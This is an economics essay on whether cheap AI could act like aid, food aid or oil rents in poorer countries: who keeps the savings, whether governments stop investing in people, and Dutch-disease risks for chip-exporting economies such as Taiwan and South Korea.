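Aid is a windfall that even a country without natural resources can receive, and much of it goes through the government. In the late 1980s, aid paid for two-thirds of Burkina Faso's government budget. Djankov, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol (2005), in *The curse of aid*, argue that corrupt politicians can take aid, as they can oil money, without having to impose unpopular taxes. They cite a survey in Uganda which found that, between 1991 and 1995, schools received only 13 percent of the grants the government had been given for them.

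Djankov and colleagues studied 108 countries that received aid between 1960 and 1999 and concluded that "aid is a bigger curse than oil". They estimated that a country that receives more aid over five years than three-quarters of the sample loses between 0.6 and one point on a ten-point index of democracy. The equivalent loss for oil was only 0.02 points.

This comparison makes aid look too harmful relative to oil. Oil producers seldom receive aid, so in a sample of aid recipients, the country at the 75th percentile for oil probably has very little of it. The long-run estimates allow a better comparison. Aid averaging 1.9 percent of GDP over the whole period would reduce a typical recipient's democracy from its initial level to zero, and so would oil revenue averaging 12.2 percent. By this measure, each percentage point of GDP in aid is still about six times as harmful to democracy as the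 same amount of oil revenue.

That is hard to believe, because donors paid for more than a third of Mali's budget in some periods, and Mali still became a democracy in the early 1990s. Donors may also send more aid to countries whose governments are already getting worse. To deal with this, Djankov and colleagues predicted each country's aid from its earlier income, its population and donors' strategic interests, which they represented partly by whether the country was in sub-Saharan Africa. But being in sub-Saharan Africa could affect democracy in many ways other than through aid.

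Later studies reached different conclusions, including Yener Altunbaş and John Thornton's *The (small) blessing of foreign aid* (2014). *Does Foreign Aid Harm Political Institutions?* (2016), by Sam Jones and Finn Tarp, found a small positive effect, mostly from steady aid meant to improve government. If even money paid to governments does not reliably make them worse, AI that people use directly is less likely to do so. The comparison with aid would fit better if donors gave AI to a ministry that decided who could use it.

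### Free grain

Food aid competes with local farmers because it supplies the same goods they produce. The economist Theodore Schultz warned in 1960 that surplus American grain could lower the prices that farmers in poor countries received and discourage them from growing more. Those farmers would be in the same position as Country C's experts.

The evidence for this is weaker than the logic suggests. In *Does Food Aid Really Have Disincentive Effects?* (2005), Awudu Abdulai, Christopher Barrett and John Hoddinott found that simple comparisons of Ethiopian households suggested food aid discouraged work and farming, but many of these effects disappeared after accounting for differences such as education and how much land a household had. In *Does Food Aid Harm the Poor?* (2007), James Levinsohn and Margaret McMillan found that more Ethiopian households bought wheat than sold it, and that the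 buyers were poorer than the sellers, so a lower price mostly helped the poor.

Haiti's experience was worse. In the mid-1990s it cut its tariff on rice, and subsidized American rice took over much of the market. Bill Clinton, who had supported the policy as president, apologized in 2010 for its effect on Haiti's ability to grow its own rice. Haiti's case involved trade rather than aid, but it may be a better guide to AI than emergency food aid because the rice stayed cheap for years.

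Grain can also lead to violence. Djankov and colleagues cite Michael Maren's argument that Somalia's civil war grew out of a struggle to control food aid. Fighters can steal and sell sacks of grain much more easily than access to a chatbot.

Free or subsidized AI is most like cheap grain, since people receive the product itself and those who used to sell it lose out. AI that a country buys at close to cost is more like imported oil or computers. The comparison with grain is probably too pessimistic, though. Farmers make up a large share of workers in many poor countries, but Björkegren reports that fewer than 10 percent of workers in low- and middle-income countries do skilled knowledge work, compared with 41 percent in high-income countries. A lawyer can also use AI to take on more cases, whereas free wheat does not help a farmer grow wheat.

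The motive for the subsidy is also different. Food donors often have a surplus to get rid of, while an AI company may be losing money now to win customers it can charge later. According to Morales (2026), in *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall*, a $200-a-month ChatGPT subscription could buy as much use as $14,000 at pay-per-use prices. This comparison exaggerates the subsidy, because pay-per-use prices include a profit and few subscribers use that much. Still, the Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* interprets AI companies' pricing as a sign that they are putting growth ahead of short-term profit.

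### Who keeps the gain from cheaper AI

Country B saved $900 million because the price of an hour's work fell to $10. Suppose AI still costs $10 to supply, but the only company selling it charges $90. Country B now saves only $100 million, and the supplier collects $800 million in rent.

Country C can end up worse off even though every buyer saves money by switching to AI. If its experts move to jobs that pay $60, they lose $400 million and buyers gain $100 million, so the country loses $300 million. The experts could prevent this by offering to work for $89, so a loss this large can happen only if something, such as fixed pay scales, stops them.

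Athey and Scott Morton's main model can produce a loss without fixed pay. One part of the economy replaces its unskilled workers with AI, and those workers crowd into the other part and push down wages there. The foreign supplier charges for each use of AI, and also charges each company a fee for access. Their formula for how AI changes a country's real income is

W₁/W₀ = (m₀/m₁)^α × (F/(F + φ))^(α/(σ-1)) × (Y₁/Y₀)^(1 + α/(σ-1))

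where 0 means without AI and 1 means with it. W is real income, m is the cost of making one unit in the part of the economy that uses AI, and α is the share of spending that goes to that part. F is a fixed fee that each company pays at home, φ is the access fee it pays abroad, σ measures how easily customers switch between companies, and Y is national income, measured in the prices of the other part of the economy.

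The three terms stand for cheaper production, fewer companies and a change in national income. Here is what happens if α is 0.4 and σ is 3:

| Invented figures | Cheap AI | Expensive AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in production cost | 50% | 10% |
| Access fee, as a share of the domestic fee | 0 | 50% |
| Change in national income (Y) | 0 | -10% |
| Change in real income (W) | +32% | -15% |

In the full model, costs and income depend on each other, so these numbers can't vary independently. But they show how a country can lose from a technology that lowers its costs, if enough of the savings go abroad.

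AI has so far become cheaper for buyers. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of reaching a given score on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming. AI companies usually charge by the token, a small piece of text, and newer models often use more tokens to answer a question, so the study multiplied the price per token by the number of tokens each model used. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of five to ten per year.

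Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives a similar range. In its example, the cost of scoring about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, fell to a third in eight months, or about fivefold per year. Epoch AI warns that the decline could slow, because very small models may never handle complicated work. The decline may also look faster on tests than it is in real use.

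Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly fall in the price of AI to better algorithms, with smaller contributions from cheaper hardware and stronger competition. But without competition, a company could have kept the savings from its better algorithms as profit instead of lowering prices.

Competition is strongest among open-weight models, because any company with enough chips can run them. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found 14 such models that were each sold by at least ten companies, while most closed models were sold by only one. Open models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones with similar test scores. This is the same discount as in the invented example, but here it is the price difference between two kinds of AI.

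Yet open models handled less than 30 percent of the tokens in that market, so many customers must be paying for something the tests don't measure. Most of these customers were app developers, and buyers in poorer countries may choose differently. *State of AI* (2026), a study of the same marketplace, finds that closed models keep their pricing power in critical work, while the most cost-conscious customers use open ones.

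Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the newest models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year. A country that wants to keep up with the leaders may therefore pay more each year, even though last year's capability becomes much cheaper.

Some suppliers seem to be making large profits. Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, takes the 85% figure from the company's filing for its stock market listing. If this is the margin on running the models, it excludes the cost of developing them, so only part of it would be rent.

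Economic rent can also go to whoever owns the scarcest input. The effective price that companies pay for tokens fell 41 percent between March and September 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*), but the cost of renting the chips that run AI rose that year (Phillips, 2026, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*). Competition between AI companies does not help buyers much if a few chip owners can raise their prices.

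Competition could also weaken. Korinek and Vipra (2024) argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* that large companies have cost advantages in AI that may push the market toward a few suppliers. A company could still choose to charge less than it can. Lehr and Restrepo (2025) calculate that a company should price AI closer to cost if it cares about public welfare as well as profit. If it mainly wants to protect jobs, it should charge more than the profit-maximizing price, at least in the short run.

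Athey and Scott Morton add that a country may lose bargaining power if AI replaces local work that would be costly to rebuild. In Country C, a monopolist cannot charge much more than $100 an hour while local experts are available at that price. If the experts retire and nobody replaces them, the monopolist can charge more. An open-weight model that does the same work would also limit the price, because buyers could run it themselves or pay any of several companies to run it.

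## Whether governments stop investing in people they no longer need

Even a country that gets AI cheaply could lose from it if its government no longer had a reason to educate its people or keep them healthy. Political scientists have studied a similar worry about oil states since the 1970s.

### Rulers who need no taxes

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, traces the modern meaning of "rentier state" to a 1970 study of Iran by Hussein Mahdavy, who applied the term to states that receive large rents from foreigners. Hazem Beblawi later added two conditions. The rents must go directly to the state, and only a few people can be involved in generating them, while everyone else distributes or spends them. An oil or copper exporter can meet these conditions, but a coffee exporter usually can't, because growing coffee produces little rent and takes many workers, and the money goes to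 private farmers.

Giacomo Luciani argued that people who pay little tax have less influence over their government. The idea comes from the history of England and France, where rulers who needed money had to grant representation in return for taxes. John Waterbury questioned whether it applies elsewhere. He found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had caused revolts, but saw little sign that they had led to demands for democracy.

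Terry Lynn Karl extended the theory beyond the Middle East in a 1997 book centered on Venezuela. Karl argued that where a state gets its money shapes its institutions, so oil exporters with very different histories end up with similar governments.

A ruler who doesn't have to answer to people may still give them a lot. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) notes that Beblawi, Luciani and Karl all expected oil governments to buy people's acceptance with generous welfare. Later theorists, including Acemoglu, expected these governments to neglect their people, because a ruler who lives on oil gains little from an educated population and may fear one.

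### Oil and democracy

Ross tested whether oil makes governments less democratic, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He scored democracy from 0 to 10 and controlled for each country's income, its score five years earlier and several other factors. He estimated that relying on oil exports as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 would lower a country's score by 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals also lowered scores, but exports of food and other farm products did not, which fits Beblawi's definition.

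Ross then checked whether taxes explained the result. Governments that got more of their revenue from taxes on income, profits and goods tended to be more democratic, but accounting for taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17 percent. Accounting for government spending reduced it by 7 percent, and accounting for military spending reduced it by 6 percent. These tests are crude, but they suggest that Luciani's argument explains only a small part of the effect.

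Ross reported a larger problem in a footnote. Oil no longer had a significant effect when he ran a regression with fixed effects, which compares each country with itself over time and so removes lasting differences such as culture and colonial history.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo centered their 2011 challenge to the theory on this kind of comparison. They collected data going back to 1800 and examined 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. As resource income rose, democracy seemed to decline in eight of them and improve in 19, while the other 26 showed no clear pattern. Haber and Menaldo concluded that there was no resource curse.

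In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed the same data and objected that Haber and Menaldo's country histories had no comparison group. Many oil countries became more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil democratized further and faster.

They also objected to treating two centuries as one period. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and until the late 1960s a few international companies kept most of the rent from oil produced outside the West. Governments then nationalized the industry or forced the companies to accept new contracts. One study they cited estimates that these takeovers raised governments' share of the profits from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974.

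From 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries did so at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Lall reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data with a better method for handling missing values and also found that oil hurt democracy only after the nationalizations.

The size of the effect is uncertain. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by about one point out of 100 if the change happened in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it happened in 1984. Andersen and Ross also say they cannot prove that nationalization caused the change.

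If this explanation is right, oil did little harm to democracy as long as foreign companies kept the rent. Countries that buy AI are in a similar position, because the rent goes to companies abroad. But the oil companies took only the profit and did not replace the work of most of the population, which AI could do.

### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource rents of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, when Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman and Teodoro Obiang in Equatorial Guinea, and each man then ruled for decades. Eibl and Hertog compare what happened to children in the two countries:

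| Deaths per 1,000 births | 1971 | 2010 | Regional average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oman | 159 | 9 | 32 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 263 | 109 | 89 |

The figures for Oman are described as child mortality and those for Equatorial Guinea as infant mortality, so the comparison may not be exact, but the difference between the countries is far too large for this mismatch to explain. In Oman, Qaboos built public services quickly. In Equatorial Guinea, Obiang's small circle kept the money, and most people remained in extreme poverty.

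Oman had oil money before it began treating its people well in 1970. Sultan Said, who ruled until then, refused to share the money. He told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." His 1968 budget gave 75 percent of spending to defense, 1.3 percent to health and 0.8 percent to education.

Meanwhile, a rebellion in the southern region of Dhofar had grown into a Marxist movement that wanted to free the whole country from the sultan and the British. A second group began to organize in the cities. In July 1970, Said's son Qaboos deposed him with British help. Both Qaboos and the British thought only development would prevent a revolution. Oman had three schools in 1970 and 68 in 1973.

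Eibl and Hertog conclude that rulers of oil states prefer to keep the money but provide welfare when an organized movement threatens to take over the central government. Oil lets them pay for both soldiers and schools. Separatist movements don't have this effect, because welfare rarely satisfies people who want their own country.

A test of this explanation covered countries around the world. In oil-rich states that faced a movement of this kind, secondary school enrollment averaged 15 percentage points higher than expected over the next 15 years. In oil-poor states, similar threats brought no consistent improvement, and primary enrollment was about six points lower than expected.

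The result for secondary schools comes from only nine oil-rich countries. It also seems to depend on what the rebels want, since leftist movements led to more welfare but religious and fascist ones did not.

Oman may be less unusual than it looks. Most studies have found that resource-rich countries do worse on health and education, but many of these studies compare countries with equal GDP. Oil raises GDP at once, so they end up comparing countries newly rich from oil with countries that had decades to build schools and hospitals. A few studies that avoid this problem found that resources improved health and education.

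### The intelligence curse, premise by premise

Drago and Laine's argument about governments, in The Intelligence Curse, has four steps:

1. States invest in people because people bring in revenue, and because people can vote a government out or overthrow it.
2. AI will do people's work better and more cheaply.
3. States will then get their revenue from companies that make or use AI.
4. States will therefore stop investing in people.

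The financial part is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a government taxes earnings at 20 percent and considers only what it will get back from each pupil, ignoring interest:

| Invented figures, per pupil | Cost of schooling | Extra lifetime earnings | Extra tax | Gain to the treasury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $5,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| AI does most skilled work | $5,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 | -$3,000 |
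| AI also makes teaching cheaper | $1,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

When AI reduces what an educated person can earn, schools become a bad investment for the treasury, though AI that teaches can make them worthwhile again. Drago and Laine give this possibility little attention, but it matters most in poor countries, where trained teachers are scarce. AI teaching stops helping if education eventually adds nothing to earnings.

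**Why states invest.** Governments also spend a lot on people who will never repay them, such as pensioners. Drago and Laine's argument can account for this, because pensioners vote. Schools are harder for it to explain, because governments have also used them to teach obedience. A ruler who needed no workers might still fund schools to keep citizens obedient, although those schools might not teach much else.

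Drago and Laine's argument is strongest if AI and robots can do nearly all work, and much weaker if people keep a large part of it. A common objection is that people will always want humans in some jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine reply that parents may want human teachers, but the state will have no reason to fund schools. That reply assumes the government no longer has a financial interest in what pupils will earn, which would be false if many people still worked as nurses, builders or farmers. Drago and Laine accept that manual work may last longer than office work, but they expect robots to take it over too.

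If few people earn wages, companies lose most of their customers, and it is unclear who would buy what AI produces. Drago and Laine answer that governments, companies and wealthy owners could trade among themselves in land, energy, chips and robots. Nothing in economics rules this out, but it would greatly change where governments get their revenue, since company taxes supplied only 11.5 percent of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022.

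Norway invests heavily in its people despite its oil, and its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine reply that few countries can copy Norway, which had good institutions before it found oil. They cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not.

A government could also tax AI companies and share the money. Drago and Laine fear that any country that did so would fall behind its competitors. But countries already compete for investment, and many of the richest still have expensive welfare states.

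Oman is the harder case for Drago and Laine, because it was not a democracy. They say that its rulers still have the same incentives and could go back to repression. Eibl and Hertog are more optimistic, since welfare programs tend to last, partly because cutting them gives opponents a cause to unite around. But Drago and Laine expect AI to spot almost every serious threat to a government, and cheap drones to make armed revolt hopeless. If so, a future sultan would not need to build schools to stay in power, and Eibl and Hertog's own theory would predict neglect.

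Drago and Laine argue that AI would be worse than oil because it keeps improving, does not run out, and can replace people in the army and the bureaucracy as well as in the economy. Oil states at least have a reason to prepare for the day the oil is gone. Saudi Arabia is trying to build other industries and has changed how it treats women at the same time.

The point about soldiers and officials is the most important, because even oil states need people to collect the money and protect the rulers. The claim that AI does not run out is less convincing. AI may last forever, but the rent from it can disappear if competitors offer something similar for less, and the price of a given level of AI ability has been falling quickly. A government that relied on taxing one successful AI company might have more reason to worry about future revenue than one with 50 years of oil left.

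### Countries that own no AI

A country that owns no AI could lose its financial reason to invest in people without gaining any revenue from AI. Whether its tax revenue would shrink depends on the price of AI and on who keeps the savings from using it.

Suppose the workers in one industry earn $100 million a year and pay 20 percent of it in tax. AI from a foreign company replaces all of them, and they find no other taxed work. The government taxes local companies' profits at 25 percent.

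| Invented example | Tax on wages | Tax on extra profits | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI costs $10 million and local companies keep the savings | -$20 million | +$22.5 million | +$2.5 million |
| AI costs $90 million and local companies keep the savings | -$20 million | +$2.5 million | -$17.5 million |
| AI costs $10 million and competition passes the savings to customers | -$20 million | 0 | -$20 million |
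| The workers served foreign customers, who now buy AI instead | -$20 million | 0 | -$20 million |

Cheap AI can leave a government's revenue about the same if the government can tax company profits. Taxing profits is difficult in practice because companies can move them abroad more easily than workers can move wages. If the savings go to customers as lower prices, the government can recover some of the lost revenue by taxing whatever else they buy.

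Poor countries may have less to lose from this at first. Their governments have usually relied more on trade taxes than on income taxes, as Ross notes, and many of their people work informally and pay no income tax. But the few people who do skilled office work probably pay a large share of the income tax these governments collect.

A government that has lost $20 million in revenue and gained nothing needs its remaining taxpayers more than before. This makes it different from a rentier state, such as an oil state, whose ruler can ignore taxpayers because the treasury is full. The government also needs people who can produce exports to pay for the AI and, unless it can afford machines for everything, it still needs soldiers, nurses and farmers. Each of these people may bring in less money than an engineer once did, but the government has no other source of income.

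This is the best argument that the intelligence curse will mostly spare countries that buy AI. But a government that needs its people does not always invest in them. Oman had no oil revenue before the 1960s, yet its rulers had built hardly any schools. Many poor countries today have neither oil nor good public services.

Governments could also change what they invest in. A government that still needs farmers and builders has a reason to pay for clinics and roads, even if AI gives it less reason to pay for universities. Its people might stay healthy and employed while the country lost the skills needed to do more advanced work itself.

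Governments without rents also have less money to spend on easing unrest. When Qaboos faced a rebellion, he could pay for both an army and schools. A government that has lost part of its tax revenue may afford only the army. In Eibl and Hertog's data, threats to oil-poor governments did not lead to better welfare.

The difference between owning and buying AI is less clear when the AI is built into a machine. In *Six takes on AI and global development*, the former development economist Tadepalli (2026) expects countries to grow by importing self-driving tractors, crop-spraying drones and warehouse robots. He imagines a fifteenth-century autocrat who cannot treat the peasants too badly because somebody has to farm the fields. The autocrat might be more willing to jail them if a time traveler gave him farms that ran themselves.

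A modern ruler could buy such farms from abroad, sell the harvest, and have an income that required almost no workers, even though a foreign company had designed the AI. The profits would be largest where the ruler also controlled good land or minerals, because competition would reduce the profit from machines that anyone could buy. Buying such farms seems more likely to create a rentier state than paying for access to a chatbot.

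### Bargaining power and surveillance

Governments need people to pay taxes, but also to run offices, judge cases and serve in the army. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that being needed gives people influence over governments, in addition to the influence they exert deliberately, such as by voting. For example, a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, and an official can ignore a cruel order.

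Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken citizens' influence over their government even if no ruler plans to seize more power. They use rentier states as an example of what happens when governments depend less on their people. A government might automate its offices because machines are cheaper and less corrupt, and its army because a neighbor has done the same. Elections could continue while voters lost much of their ability to change what the government does.

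A government does not need AI rents to replace soldiers and officials with AI, so this could happen even in a country that buys all its AI. But the government would then depend on a foreign supplier for its security. A ruler who worries that the army might refuse orders may worry almost as much that a foreign company could switch off the AI that replaced it.

Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and companies stop investing in skills because they expect AI to replace them. A student who thinks machines will soon translate better than any person has little reason to spend four years studying translation, even if the prediction is wrong. A ministry of education could reason the same way. This disinvestment can start before AI takes any jobs, and it does not depend on who owns the AI. Kulveit and colleagues present it as a plausible incentive but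 do not measure how many people respond to it.

Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) applies similar concerns to poorer countries. Elites there have often accepted better government because they needed productive workers, and automation could take away the bargaining power this gives workers. AI also makes it cheaper to watch people and control what they read. A government that can suppress opposition cheaply has less reason to win support by providing public services.

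Surveillance can work even when the police arrest nobody, because people who think they will be caught may never organize. Governments that cannot build such systems can already get them from abroad. Rethink Priorities adds that skilled people may leave as politics gets worse, including some of those best able to improve it.

For countries without AI rents, cheap surveillance is a bigger danger than the loss of tax revenue. It weakens the political reason to invest in people, which is what changed Oman. A dictator without oil or AI rents would still have a financial reason to want people to be productive. The result might resemble South Korea under its military governments, which suppressed opponents but also built schools, or the many dictatorships that suppressed opponents and built very little.

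AI could also improve some governments. Rethink Priorities thinks it could help them collect taxes and detect fraud where institutions already work reasonably well, but warns that software is of little use if officials will not enforce the rules against powerful people.

Tadepalli makes a similar distinction between countries. He fears that governments in developing countries, especially the poorest, will let their citizens fall into total poverty once they no longer need them. He is not worried that AI will make governments in rich democracies repressive or neglectful, because democratic norms there are strong.

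Research on oil partly supports him. Caselli and Tesei (2011), in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, found that resource windfalls made autocracies more autocratic but did not affect the political system in democracies. This finding, like Masi and Ricciuti's, is about democracy, not wealth, so a poor country with a well-established democracy may be safer than a rich monarchy. The countries most at risk are probably those that hold elections but whose rulers can easily get around them.

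Strong democracies have never faced quite this situation, though. When Norway found oil, Norwegians kept their jobs and could still strike. If AI replaced most workers, people would have to rely on their votes alone to influence the government.

### What would count as evidence

Drago and Laine suggest tracking where governments get their money, and say the intelligence curse is taking hold when a typical government's revenue looks more like Saudi Arabia's or Norway's than like the OECD average. But Norway is also their example of a country that escaped the curse, despite its rentier revenue. A rise in company taxes would therefore show only that governments' incentive to invest in people had changed, not that they had stopped investing.

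The test also works badly for countries that buy AI. They would not see a surge in revenue from AI companies, because those companies are abroad. A more useful sign would be a fall in the share of revenue that comes from taxing wages, with nothing replacing it.

School spending would then show how governments respond, but the total could mislead. A government that loses a fifth of its revenue and cuts everything by a fifth is short of money but has not necessarily lost interest in its people. If it cuts schools by half while protecting the police and the army, it has changed its priorities. Said's 1968 budget, which gave defense about 94 times as much as education, is an extreme example of favoring the army over schools.

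Education spending could also fall for good reasons, since many countries will have fewer children and AI may make teaching cheaper. Researchers would therefore need to look at what pupils learn and how many stay in school. Secondary enrollment is more informative than primary enrollment, because even poor countries have found it fairly easy to enroll nearly all young children. Child mortality would help show whether a government that has stopped training engineers has also stopped trying to keep people alive.

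A cut in school spending would be poor evidence if it came before AI use grew. Studying only countries that use a lot of AI would repeat the mistake that Andersen and Ross found in Haber and Menaldo's country histories. A better study would compare countries with similar incomes and political systems, only some of which had relied heavily on taxing the kind of work that AI replaced. If the governments that relied on those taxes cut the share of their budgets spent on schools and health, and the others did not, that would be good evidence that governments invest less in people when they need them less.

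## Countries that earn money from the AI boom: exchange rates, minerals and data centres

Some countries earn foreign income from AI, unlike those that only buy it. Taiwan and South Korea sell chips, the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) sells metals, and several countries host data centers for foreign companies. These countries could therefore suffer from Dutch disease and the other parts of the resource curse that depend on foreign income.

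### How a boom shrinks other industries

*Booming Sector and De-Industrialisation in a Small Open Economy* (Corden and Neary, 1982) divides an economy into three sectors: a booming industry (such as energy), manufacturing, and local services (such as restaurants and construction). World markets set the prices of energy and manufactured goods, while the price of services depends on demand at home.

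A boom can shrink manufacturing in two ways. In the resource movement effect, the booming industry hires workers away from factories. In the spending effect, people spend some of the new income on services. Restaurants and builders raise their prices and hire more workers, which pushes up wages. Factories have to match those wages, but they can't raise their prices because foreign competitors sell the same goods. If the booming industry employs few people, most of the damage comes from the spending effect, as it did with North Sea oil in Britain.

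Manufacturing always shrinks in the simplest version of the model, where only workers can move between industries, but it may not shrink if capital can move too. The boom also makes the country as a whole richer, because the model gives factories no value beyond the goods they make. Corden and Neary say their analysis applies equally to booms outside mining, such as the growth of advanced industries in Ireland and Japan.

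For Dutch disease to do lasting harm, then, factories must provide something that other industries don't. Van Wijnbergen (1984), in *The 'Dutch disease'*, suggested that factories provide learning by doing. He noted that every country that had developed successfully since the Second World War had promoted industries that trade with the rest of the world. Krugman (1987), in *The narrow moving band, the Dutch disease*, built a different model on the same idea.

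### A worked example

Suppose a country has 1,000 workers, each paid 10 a year, with 400 in export factories and 600 in local services. The country then starts earning an extra 1,000 a year from an industry that employs nobody, and residents spend half of it on imports and half on local services. At a wage of 10, the 500 spent on services pays for 50 more service workers, who come from the factories. This example keeps wages fixed for simplicity, but in practice service companies would have to pay more to attract these workers.

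Suppose also that factory productivity grows by 1 percent a year for every 100 people who work in the factories.

| Invented figures | Without the windfall | With the windfall |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in export factories | 400 | 350 |
| Workers in local services | 600 | 650 |
| Yearly growth in factory productivity | 4% | 3.5% |
| Factory productivity after 20 years (100 at the start) | 219 | 199 |

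Factory productivity ends up about 9 percent lower than it would have been. If the booming industry also hired 50 people from the factories, growth would fall to 3 percent.

If each worker produces 10 a year at the start and only factory productivity grows, the country is still better off for almost 17 years, because its total income, including the windfall, is higher than it would have been without the windfall. After that it is lower. If the windfall stops after 20 years and the 50 workers return to the factories, income is about 5 percent lower than if there had been no windfall.

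These losses depend on which workers learn by doing. Van Wijnbergen and Krugman assumed that only workers in industries that trade with other countries do, and that none of this learning spreads to the rest of the economy. *Learning by doing and the Dutch disease* (Torvik, 2001) shows that a windfall can raise or lower productivity if service workers learn too. In the example, if service workers learned as quickly as factory workers and passed on everything they learned to the factories, moving 50 people would not slow growth.

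Torvik also points out that many African countries restricted imports of manufactured goods, so their factories sold mainly at home, as service companies do. A windfall could help such factories by giving their customers more money.

### What happens to factories in practice

*The implications of natural resource exports for non-resource trade* (Harding and Venables, 2015) studied countries that export more fuel and metal than they import. Each extra dollar of resource exports reduced their other exports by 74 cents and raised their imports by 23 cents, compared with 50 cents for each in the invented example. Manufactured goods accounted for 46 of the 74 cents, although they made up less than half of non-resource exports.

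Countries with higher incomes and better governments lost more exports, at least partly because they export more manufactured goods. A very poor country may have few export factories to lose, though a boom could still make it harder to build new ones.

Hunt Allcott and Daniel Keniston found, by contrast, that oil and gas booms in US counties helped local manufacturers. Harding and Venables attribute this mainly to factories that supply the oil and gas industry. However, comparing counties, like comparing Brazilian towns, would miss most of the harm if an oil boom raised the value of the dollar and hurt factories across the country.

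Norway's experience suggests that the kind of boom matters. In 1969 its output per person was 65 percent of Sweden's, and by 2014 it was almost 150 percent. The share of Norwegians working in industries that compete with foreign producers fell faster than in Sweden, as expected with Dutch disease, but productivity grew faster too. Bjørnland, Thorsrud and Torvik (2018), in *Dutch Disease Dynamics Reconsidered*, attribute this to what Norwegian companies learned from the oil industry. Foreign companies ran the first oil fields, but the government insisted on Norwegian participation, and shipyard welders became experts in deep-sea technology.

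Bjørnland and colleagues estimated the effects of higher oil activity and higher oil prices separately. An oil boom that made Norway's oil service companies more productive also raised productivity in nearly all other industries. A rise in the oil price did not have this effect. They add that countries with weak institutions usually import oil services, so those countries earn money from oil but don't learn from doing the work themselves.

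Middelanis (2022) notes that decades of research have not settled whether Dutch disease exists. Harding and Venables make a good case that resource booms reduce other exports, but this does not show that losing those exports makes countries poorer in the long run.

### The United States

In October 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warned that AI was giving the United States a form of Dutch disease. He argued that the boom was taking capital, electricity and workers from other industries, according to Stocktwits' *AI Boom Is Triggering 'Dutch Disease' In The US Economy*. High interest rates were hurting housing and car sales but hardly slowed AI companies' heavy spending.

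This is mostly the resource movement effect, and so far it seems small. Economists at Goldman Sachs put AI investment at about $600 billion in 2026, or 2 percent of GDP, according to Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect*. They estimated that AI companies' borrowing had raised other companies' borrowing costs by only 0.05 percentage points, which might reduce other investment by $10 billion. They also found that data centers were drawing builders away from other projects, because their profit margins were more than twice those on other construction.

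*AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, compared countries by how well prepared they were for AI. Business investment grew faster in the better-prepared countries. They also tended to invest more in total, which suggests that AI was not simply displacing investment in housing or public projects. But these countries may have invested more for reasons unrelated to AI.

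A shortage of electricians or a rise in interest rates can also pass quickly. Slok's comparison implies lasting damage only if people learn more in the industries that lose workers than they do in AI and construction, which seems unlikely.

### Taiwan and South Korea

The comparison with oil works better for chip exporters. South Korea's GDP at current prices was 21.9 percent higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and chip exports accounted for 70 percent of the increase, according to IntelliNews' *Bank of Korea flags semiconductor inflation risks* (2026). Aldasoro and colleagues report that five companies earned 43 percent of the country's export income in the first quarter, up from 27 percent two years earlier.

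South Korea's central bank has warned of a "semiconductor Dutch disease" if capital and workers keep moving into one industry, according to The Korea Times' *Chip-driven growth could fuel Dutch disease risks*. Korean exporters in other industries are already struggling, but there are explanations besides Dutch disease. AMRO's *Annual Consultation Report Korea 2025* (2026) mentions US tariffs, and Financial News (2026) attributes the trouble in cars, steel and petrochemicals to oversupply, weak demand and energy costs.

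Causes are also hard to separate in Taiwan. The Taipei Times (2026) reported in January that exports at the machine-tool maker Litz Hitech had fallen 30 percent. The company faced a strong Taiwanese currency, which Dutch disease could explain, but also an unrelated US tariff nearly three times its profit margin.

Taiwan's central bank rejects the diagnosis of Dutch disease. It said that exports from traditional industries rose 7.7 percent in the first five months of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan. These exports might have grown faster without the chip boom, but they should have fallen if Dutch disease were severe. Academia Sinica reports that exports of electronics and communications products rose about 62 percent in the first half of the year.

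Chipmakers spend much of their income on foreign equipment and materials, which reduces the risk of Dutch disease but does not remove it. An article in the Taipei Times (2025) went further, arguing that this spending means chips cannot cause Dutch disease in the way gas does. But a country's current account surplus is roughly what it earns abroad minus what it spends there, so it already excludes this spending, and Goldman Sachs forecasts that Taiwan's surplus could exceed 20 percent of GDP in 2026, according to TrendForce's *AI exports push Taiwan's current account surplus close to 20% of GDP*.

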